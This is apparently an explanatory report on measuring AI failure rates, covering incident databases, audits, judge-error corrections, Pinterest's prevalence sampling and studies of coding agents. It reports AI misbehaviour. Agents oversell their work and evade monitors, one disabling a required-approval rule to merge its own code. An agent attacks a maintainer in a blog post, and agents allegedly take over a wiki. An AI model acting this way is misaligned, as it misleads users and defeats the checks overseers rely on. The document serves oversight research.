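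Harms tend to be most visible when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and when the victims speak English and can attract attention. Slow harms to poor or remote communities are the least visible. A database can therefore be a poor guide to which kinds of AI failure are most common, even if every entry is accurate.

### Chatbots and self-harm

To see how much these problems matter in practice, Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer this question: when people in the US seek support from an AI system about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in what share of conversations does the system encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?

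A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It also estimated how many separate harms each incident involved, which gave a total of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Two composite reports account for nearly all of that increase. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The AI could have failed in those users' conversations, but it didn't necessarily. The other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms, and it counted characters rather than conversations. Three more of the 12 matches came from safety tests in which researchers tried to get a bad answer. Only six were individual cases.

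AIM had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite reports, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. So depending on the database and the cleaning, the number of matches rose threefold, sixfold or nearly tenfold.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated exposure and harm from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this share to all US chatbot users. They inferred the failure rate from OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations of this kind. They estimated that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

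| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the AI failed | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% | about 0.6 times |

By these estimates, total harm grew even though the rate of harm per conversation fell. A regulator needs the total to decide how much support to fund for people at risk, and an engineer needs the rate to check whether the safeguards work.

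The estimated levels are probably less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI tested its models on challenging conversations, so a 60% failure rate is likely too high for ordinary ones. The 0.15% figure comes from one company in one year, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the growing number of chatbot users. The only evidence for the fall in the failure rate is OpenAI's tests of its own models. After roughly allowing for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that exposure rose while the failure rate fell, a 10% probability that the failure rate rose and exposure did not fall, and a 32% probability of no clear answer.

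### Checking news reports against compulsory ones

In most fields nobody can check an incident database against a full record of failures, but self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, along with how many miles their cars drive themselves each year. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test the AI Incident Database. One of the co-authors, Sean McGregor, started the database, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

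The monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database tracked the number of collisions reported to the DMV poorly. Over 85 months, the correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for delays in news coverage, gave a correlation of at most 0.199, which wasn't statistically significant.

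They also sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare incidents that safety measures keep under control. They did this separately for the database and the DMV reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

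(15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Part of this failure comes from how few self-driving incidents reach the database. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, while companies reported at least one collision to the DMV every month, so the two sources could agree in at most 39 months (46%). The sources also cover different events. The database's series includes some crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supposed to be supervising. The DMV's reports include minor bumps, some of which may have been another driver's fault. The test is good evidence that news-based counts can't stand in for a count of all collisions. It is weaker evidence on whether they track serious collisions, which journalists are more likely to cover.

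Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage figures to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall by 0.023 a month. They conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), meaning that if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. Journalists may also have become less interested in minor crashes as self-driving cars became familiar, which would lower the recorded rate even if the cars were no safer.

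Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more than an algorithm from the same database by reading the reports. They read the reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's departure after a crash in 2023. Their argument is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history and had seen the DMV data, so a fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen that data. The turning points also coincide with changes in how many cars were on the road, which makes them better evidence of exposure than of how safe each car was.

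### A fivefold rise in posts about scheming

News coverage is especially thin for technical failures that hurt nobody, such as an agent that ignores an instruction and then lies about it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for these failures on X instead. They wanted to find scheming, or covert misalignment, and related behaviour such as openly disobeying the user.

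They collected five months of posts, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and narrowed them down as follows:

1. A search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
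4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of related posts:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The comparison with related posts is a useful control. The share of screened posts with credible evidence of an incident roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the three rows did not grow by similar amounts. They should have if people had only been talking more about AI misbehaviour, or if the search had begun to return more posts of every kind.

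Errors by the model that scored the posts could be common, but they are also unlikely to explain the growth in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked its scores against human judgements on only 52 posts, too few to detect a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month would be false, and about 53 of the 319 in the last. The real incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold, so a constant false-positive rate would hide some of the growth. The result would be less certain if the false-positive rate had risen because posts had changed, for example because convincing fake screenshots had become popular. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a small change in how posts looked could have raised many of them to that threshold.

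The control can't separate a higher failure rate from greater use of agents. Several new agent products came out during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts. The screened posts also included vague worries and complaints about ordinary chatbots, and there is no reason to expect those to grow as fast as agent use. The control also doesn't account for changes in who posts evidence. More software developers may have joined the discussion, and they are more likely than most people to post a screenshot of what an agent did. If agents did 3.5 times as much work in the last month as in the first, and their users became 1.4 times as likely to post evidence of a failure, incidents would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the failure rate.

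Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this. They list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes, and say their method can't reliably track that tendency. A closer control would be screenshots of ordinary bugs in the same agents. If those had also increased about fivefold, more use and more posting would probably explain the whole rise. If they had only doubled, the evidence that agents were scheming more often would be much stronger.

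### What incomplete records can still establish

A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, even when the number of uses is unknown. The highest-scoring incident in the X study involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The volunteer wrote his own account, and the owner released the agent's instructions, which had not told it to behave this way. Until such cases appeared, a sceptic could reasonably argue that such behaviour occurs only in artificial tests.

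A database can also set a lower bound on the number of failures if its entries are genuine and distinct. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a safe lower bound. That seems right for most harms, but in the self-harm example, the 10,014 "harms" in 2025 didn't set a lower bound because most of them weren't failures. The individual cases do set one, but a lower bound of half a dozen isn't much help when the estimated total is four million.

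Incident databases are better suited to early warning than to estimating failure rates. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a cluster of them can reveal a fault before anyone dies, even without an accurate rate. Early warning depends on fast reporting, and speed varies widely between sources. Someone can find a post on X within minutes, while self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database.

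Trends in recorded incidents are informative if the chance that a failure is recorded stays the same. If a database captures 2% of failures in two consecutive years, a doubling of recorded incidents means that failures doubled, even if nobody knows the 2% figure. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare years, and they are right that a stable bias cancels out, but it is hard to find evidence that the bias was stable. A new editor, a famous lawsuit or a change to AIM's sorting model could each alter the chance of recording, and nobody could detect this from the counts alone. Having the same people apply the same search to both years is a partial check, because it removes changes in how the database classifies stories.

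Richards and colleagues use the AI Incident Database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure. This avoids the problem, because comparing responses to similar incidents doesn't require knowing how common those incidents are. The researchers found, for instance, that many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response, even though those responsible were known. Their sample is just as skewed, and they warn that the patterns may not hold for all AI incidents.

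### Choosing what to divide by

Better recording would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because a rate also needs a denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of one the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Miles driven work well for cars. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of fakes people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm, but nobody counts any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track applicants, but that figure doesn't measure how many decisions the software influences.

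Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case, because AI affects a patient's care at several levels. He describes three possible denominators. Suppose a hospital records 50 harmful outcomes in a year in which AI played some part in 10,000 patient visits:

| Denominator | Number in a year | Harmful outcomes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of an AI model, whether or not anyone saw them | 2,000,000 | 2.5 |
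| Decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 100 |
| Patient visits in which any AI was active | 10,000 | 500 |

All three rates describe the same 50 outcomes. A supplier would prefer the rate per output, but if an update made the software recalculate each patient's risk twice as often, that rate would halve while the same number of patients came to harm. The rate per visit doesn't have this flaw, but it gives equal weight to a visit in which AI scheduled the appointment and one in which AI chose the drug. The rate per decision is probably the best of the three for judging how AI affects care. Most hospitals' record systems don't yet log decisions as a separate category, though in principle they could.

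Even a good denominator wouldn't establish that AI caused the harm. Some of the 50 patients might have fared just as badly without it, and finding out would require comparing them with similar patients whose doctors had no AI. An average can also hide differences between groups, so Santoro wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

For deliberate misuse, there may be no usable denominator. Attackers don't announce how often they use AI, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that they couldn't classify either trend. Abraham and colleagues used a stand-in for the number of deepfakes: the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. But stars measure how many people liked or bookmarked a program,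 and one person who never starred it could use it to make thousands of videos.

### What companies have to report

Legal reporting duties could provide a more systematic source of incident reports than news coverage does. Those now in force for general AI systems are narrow and give the public very little information.

The EU's AI Act has two incident-reporting requirements. Article 55 requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 73, reports on AI in high-risk uses go to national authorities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a duty to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. Santoro expected reporting on high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for those systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just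 Started Asking for Proof*). Article 73 will presumably have little effect until those rules apply.

Two incidents at OpenAI show how much the number of reports depends on the threshold for reporting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions in May 2026 and took control of a German wiki. OpenAI filed a report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the law may not have required one, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was no obvious serious damage to property. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent no formal report about another safety incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the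 law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. A count of formal reports would therefore include the wiki incident and miss RubyGems, for reasons that may have little to do with which was worse.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes somewhat further. Hennis points out that it calls for companies to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess their risks. But companies don't have to report them to the AI Office. The code also sets reporting deadlines, though Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that none of them covers an event like the wiki takeover.

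Even the regulator seems to lack a reliable count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The request suggests that the existing reporting duty had not produced a complete list.

In the US, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as narrower than the EU's rules. The two laws apply to a handful of companies and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires the reports to be public. California may expand its rules. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the governor ordered state agencies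 in September 2026 to recommend changes, including broader incident reporting. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Even when the law requires companies to report failures, they can't report ones they haven't noticed. For example, Anthropic couldn't have reported its agents' break-ins during the months before it found them.

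None of these AI laws appears to require companies to report how much people use their systems, which is why California's collision reports are so useful. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the number of sessions each year, broken down by type of work and published alongside the number of incidents. AI companies already count sessions to run their services and bill customers, so the figure should be easy to produce. They may be reluctant to publish it because competitors could use it to see how fast each part of the business is growing.

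## Estimating the true rate with random audits and statistical corrections

A company that logs its own AI traffic can estimate how many failures the monitor missed by running a random audit. Reviewers read a random sample that includes unflagged cases, with each case's probability of selection known.

### Auditing the unflagged sessions

In the million-session example, the monitor left 989,110 sessions unflagged, and 100 of those were failures. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of them, or 9,891 sessions, and judge each one correctly. They should find about one failure, which scales up to about 100 missed failures. Adding the 900 confirmed in the queue gives 1,000 failures, a base rate of 0.1%.

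That estimate is right, but it is based on a single case. With 100 missed failures, reviewers have a 37% chance of finding none in an audit of this size, a 37% chance of finding one and a 26% chance of finding more. If they find exactly one, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 557 missed failures, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 62% (900 out of 1,457) to 99.7% (900 out of 903).

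The base rate is much less uncertain, at 0.09% to 0.15%, because reviewers counted 900 of the failures directly and only the number of missed failures is uncertain. Using the flags narrows this interval considerably. If reviewers had instead read the same number of sessions (20,781, counting the queue and the audit) drawn at random from the whole million, they would have found about 21 failures, and the interval would have been 0.06% to 0.15%.

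If reviewers find no failures in *n* randomly chosen sessions, they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, the rate among all the sessions they sampled from is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If that rate is *q*, the chance of drawing *n* sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* × *q* is about 3. The next table applies the rule to audits of different sizes, assuming each session takes ten minutes to read.

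| Unflagged sessions read, none a failure | Reading time | Most failures the monitor could have missed | Highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 989,110 | 99% |
| 300 | 50 hours | about 9,900 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | about 990 | 0.19% |
| 9,891 | 1,649 hours | about 300 | 0.12% |

The first 50 hours of reading lower the limit from 99% to 1.1%, and the next 1,600 hours lower it only to 0.12%. An organisation that can't do a large audit therefore still has a strong reason to do a small one. It would learn very little about the monitor's sensitivity, but it could rule out that the system fails unnoticed in a few percent of sessions.

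### Reading suspicious sessions more often

Missed failures are probably more common among sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold, so reviewers can find more of them in the same reading time by sampling those sessions more heavily. To avoid biasing the estimate, they then have to count each failure as 1 divided by its session's chance of being selected. A failure from a session with a 25% chance counts as 4, and one from a session with a 0.5% chance counts as 200. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is correct on average as long as every session had some chance of being selected and someone recorded that chance.

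Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. The other 969,110 scored lower and contain 20. Reviewers still have time for 9,891 sessions, and can divide them in different ways:

| Sessions read near the threshold | Sessions read from the rest | Weight of a failure near the threshold | Weight of a failure from the rest | Failures they expect to find | Typical error in the estimate of 100 |
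|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (a uniform 1%) | 9,691 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 2,200 | 7,691 | 9 | 126 | 9 | 56 |
| 5,000 | 4,891 | 4 | 198 | 20 | 65 |
| 9,000 | 891 | 2.2 | 1,088 | 36 | 148 |

Moderate oversampling nearly halves the typical error, but heavier oversampling increases it because a single heavily weighted failure can then dominate the estimate. With 5,000 sessions near the threshold, nine audits in ten would include no failure from the low-scoring group, and reviewers would estimate about 80 missed failures. In the remaining one in ten, they would find one such failure, count it as 198, and estimate about 278. The estimates average 100 over many audits, though hardly any single audit comes close to that figure.

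A team that judged its audit by the number of failures it caught would choose the design in the last row, which gives the worst estimate of the four. That design is sensible for finding and fixing failures, so a team should decide whether it wants to do that or estimate the failure rate before it draws the sample.

If reviewers read nothing from the low-scoring group, their estimate would always be near 80, with a narrow interval, and reading more cases near the threshold would never reveal the other 20. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses earlier answers to choose each case to label. Their proof requires every remaining case to keep at least a fixed fraction of the chance of being selected that it would have under uniform sampling. They also warn that their basic uncertainty formula sometimes gives intervals that are too narrow, and they propose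 a correction. Rare failures should make this problem worse, because an audit that happens to include no heavily weighted failure gives no sign of how much one would have changed the result.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Few organisations will pay people to read 10,000 random transcripts a month, but a language model can read them cheaply. If such a judge calls a share *a* of all sessions failures, the formula from the confusion-matrix method corrects that share for the judge's mistakes:

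*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *s* is the judge's sensitivity and *f* is its false-positive rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges and estimates *s* and *f* from a calibration set, which is a sample of cases that people have also labelled.

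Suppose the judge performs like the monitor in the million-session example, with a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of 1.089%. If the developer mismeasured the false-positive rate as 1.05%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.04%, less than half the true 0.1%. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from a flag rate of almost the same size, so a small error in either changes the estimate a lot.

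Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies any error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², so a judge with a sensitivity of 31% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives an estimate about three times as uncertain as the judge in the example. The paper also identifies a problem with using one calibration set to compare two AI models. Suppose both models fail in 0.1% of sessions, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sessions from the first model and 1.5% from the second, perhaps because of the second model's style. Someone who applied the 1% figure to both would conclude that the second model fails in 0.66% of sessions, more than six times as often as the first.

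The correction is less error-prone when the problem is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw figure of 20% unchanged, because at that level the false alarms and misses happen to cancel out.

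The hardest part is usually measuring the false-positive rate, since it takes many cases that are known to be acceptable. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how many papers on a large preprint server were written by language models. To measure false positives, they ran their detector on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It attributed 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the others to a language model, and nearly all of those attributions must have been wrong. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that language models wrote 28.2% of review papers in 2025 and 18.9% of the rest. Reversing the correction gives about 38% and 20%, so false positives accounted for nearly half of the apparent gap between review papers and the rest.

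Elazar and Antoniak use text written before ChatGPT to measure a detector's false positives. No comparable period exists for AI failures, but some sessions can't contain a particular failure. For example, an agent with permission only to read files can't delete any, so every deletion the judge reports in its sessions is a false alarm. These sessions may be easier to judge than ordinary ones, which would make the measured false-positive rate too low. Older text may also be unrepresentative, because human writing may have changed since 2022. Elazar and Antoniak also assume that the detector misses nothing, so their estimates are probably too low in that respect.

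An organisation may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of sessions the judge flags. For a failure limit of 0.2%, the judge in the example would have to flag fewer than 1% + (90% − 1%) × 0.2%, or 1.178%, of sessions. The observed 1.089% is below that limit, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate could reverse the result.

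No statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from a judge that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, mostly through long test conversations. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects in them. A language-model judge in the same system often described such defects in its notes, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule. For these defects, the gate's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both zero, so the correction formula divides zero by zero. The rule of three doesn't help either, because applying it to the gate's verdicts shows only that the gate flags at most about 3% of conversations.

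### Combining machine labels with human ones

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in use as on the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by having people label a random sample of the actual traffic. The simplest version is

estimate = average machine label over all sessions + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

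The first term uses all the data but includes the machine's mistakes. The second measures those mistakes on a small sample and corrects for them. Skipping the second term means treating predicted labels as real ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that this leads researchers to find effects that don't exist.

Suppose people label 10,000 sessions drawn at random from the million. They should find ten failures, or 0.1%, while the monitor would have flagged about 109 of the same sessions, or 1.09%. In this sample, the flag rate overestimates the failure rate by 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting that from the overall flag rate of 1.089% gives about 0.1%, the true base rate.

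The human labels alone would have given the same answer with less uncertainty. The monitor raises so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more noise than its labels remove. A more general version of the method multiplies every machine label by a number λ (lambda), which sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

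| What the estimate uses, with 10,000 human labels | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.032 |
| Human labels and the monitor, λ = 1 | 0.100 |
| Human labels and the monitor, best λ (0.083) | 0.030 |
| Human labels and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, best λ | 0.014 |

The best λ for the monitor is almost the same as its precision, because each flag should count as about 8% of a failure. Even with that λ, the monitor barely helps. The more accurate judge in the last row, which also has a sensitivity of 90%, is worth about five times as many human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists evaluating language models among the method's main uses, and the method should work well there for common problems such as unhelpful answers. For rare failures, it requires a low false-positive rate that few of the monitors tested so far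 come near.

A team with the ordinary monitor would get a better estimate by having people read everything it flags and audit 1% of the rest. This takes about twice as many human labels, but the typical error is 0.01 percentage points, a third of the error from 10,000 purely random labels.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Social media companies have faced the same problem for years, because user reports are a biased sample of the harmful content on a platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

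Each day the system draws a random sample of posts. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The constant keeps every post eligible, including those with scores near zero. To calculate the estimate, the system divides each post's views by its chance of selection. The views cancel out, leaving roughly 1 divided by the risk score, so a violating post with a score of 0.02 counts about 25 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the score affects only which posts the system picks.

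A language model then labels each post, following a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed. Before a new measurement goes live, its results must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After that, people check a random subset of each day's sample, and specialists periodically retest the model on posts whose correct labels they have already decided.

Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, which can inflate the estimate when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable posts would report a rate of 0.19%, and about half the violations it reported would be false. Missing 10% of violations can lower the estimate by at most a tenth, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer. They therefore also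 treat any sudden rise as suspect until the system has relabelled the same posts and specialists have checked the most influential ones.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For an AI system that fails in 0.1% of sessions, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.01% to avoid the correction. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 acceptable sessions with no false alarms.

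Using the risk score made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times higher than sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. Labelling costs less than a tenth of what human review did. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. This is direct evidence that flagged cases can be a poor guide to prevalence.

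A simulation in the paper shows the same trade-off as the audit table above. Weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample on the riskiest posts, so a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Making the risk scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

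The people who built the system also wrote the paper, and Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can check the mathematics but not the results. The method should transfer to AI oversight more easily than the accuracy of the labels, because judging an agent's transcript may require following hundreds of steps, while a post is usually an image or a short video with some text. Even on posts, the models differed considerably. For one policy, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single trained reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more.

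An AI company could also weight each session by exposure, meaning the number of people its output affects, so that a mistake in widely used software counts more than one in a script that nobody ran.

### Severe misbehaviour by coding agents

The research lab Transluce has produced the closest thing to a public base rate for misbehaviour by AI agents. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), its researchers had a language model read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. The model read every session, flagged or not, which avoids the main problem with relying on flagged sessions alone.

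It looked for two kinds of behaviour, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than it is. Monitor evasion is weakening a check on its work without permission. For example, one agent switched off the rule that another person must approve changes, merged its own code, and switched the rule back on. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

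The researchers used Claude Opus 5 as the judge, refined its instructions on 100 random sessions, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. For each case marked severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best argument that the behaviour hadn't occurred and then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

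This recheck removes false positives, which matter most when failures are rare, but it can't recover misses because the second model saw only the cases that the first had marked severe. If the first judge passed over an instance or called it minor, it stayed out of the severe count. The true rate therefore depends on error rates that the recheck doesn't reveal:

| Sensitivity of the whole process | False-positive rate of the whole process | True rate implied by a measured 1.9% |
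|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.8% |

A modest audit would narrow this range. If people read 500 random sessions that the process had not marked severe and found no severe evasion, the true rate could be at most about 2.5%. The researchers marked a case severe only when the transcript alone provided strong evidence, and they say omissions, such as quietly skipping a required review, were hard to detect. Both facts suggest the process missed some cases, so 1.9% seems more likely to be too low than too high for these sessions.

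The measured rate may not hold for other sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. If sessions were independent, a sample of several thousand would have a chance error of about 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, but with so many cases from one person, the real uncertainty is much larger. Many sessions also had no checks to evade. If only a quarter had them, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%.

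*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a selected sample because it covers only developers who installed a tool from the company Entire, worked in public repositories and chose to share their logs. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Between April and September 2026, the dataset grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of agents' code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. Better agents may explain some of that rise, and so may the arrival of different developers.

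The most worrying gap is that the tool saves a session only when the developer commits code, so it may miss sessions that went so badly that the developer abandoned everything. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could lower their average success rating of 73 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero, the average would be 66, and at 30% it would be 51. The severe-misbehaviour rates could be too low for the same reason. If 10% of all sessions are missing and severe evasion is five times as common in them, the overall rate is 2.7% rather than 1.9%.

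Researchers sometimes rebalance data to make it more varied rather than to estimate a rate. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used sessions from a filtered early release of SWE-chat as starting points for tests of agents. A random 100 of those sessions would have included about 31 from Entire's repository, so the paper took at most four sessions from each repository. A failure rate measured on the resulting test set would describe the average repository more than the average session.

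A second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. That is about 0.8 episodes per session, compared with severe evasion in one session out of 53. The two results are compatible because most of these episodes were annoyances, such as misunderstanding a request.

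Tang and colleagues checked for both false positives and missed episodes. A second pass by a language model rejected 46% of the episodes the first pass had extracted. Two experts then judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine, and in a separate check of 30 whole sessions they found that the process had caught most of the episodes it should have. But an episode counted only if the developer objected, so the study leaves out every failure the developer didn't notice. Transluce's judge could in principle catch those failures, so its lower number is more useful for estimating hidden misbehaviour.

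### Objections to auditing

The most obvious objection to random audits is the time they take. Reading 9,891 sessions at ten minutes each would take one person most of a year and might turn up only one failure. If a system's failures do little harm and are easy to spot, that time may well be better spent fixing the failures already in the queue. A company has a stronger reason to audit when it relies on a low failure rate to justify giving its agents more freedom, because the queue of flagged failures can't show that the rate is low. A 300-session audit takes about 50 hours, and a language model can do much of the reading if people check a random sample of its verdicts.

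Privacy is a more serious difficulty for customer data. A flag gives a company a reason to read a particular conversation, which a random audit lacks. Pinterest labels posts without using viewers' identities, restricts who can see the samples and limits how long it keeps them, but a private chatbot conversation is more sensitive than a post. A company could ask users for permission, but the sample would no longer be random, and people who agree may use the system differently from those who refuse. Auditing the company's internal agents avoids most of this problem, and those agents often have the most access to important systems.

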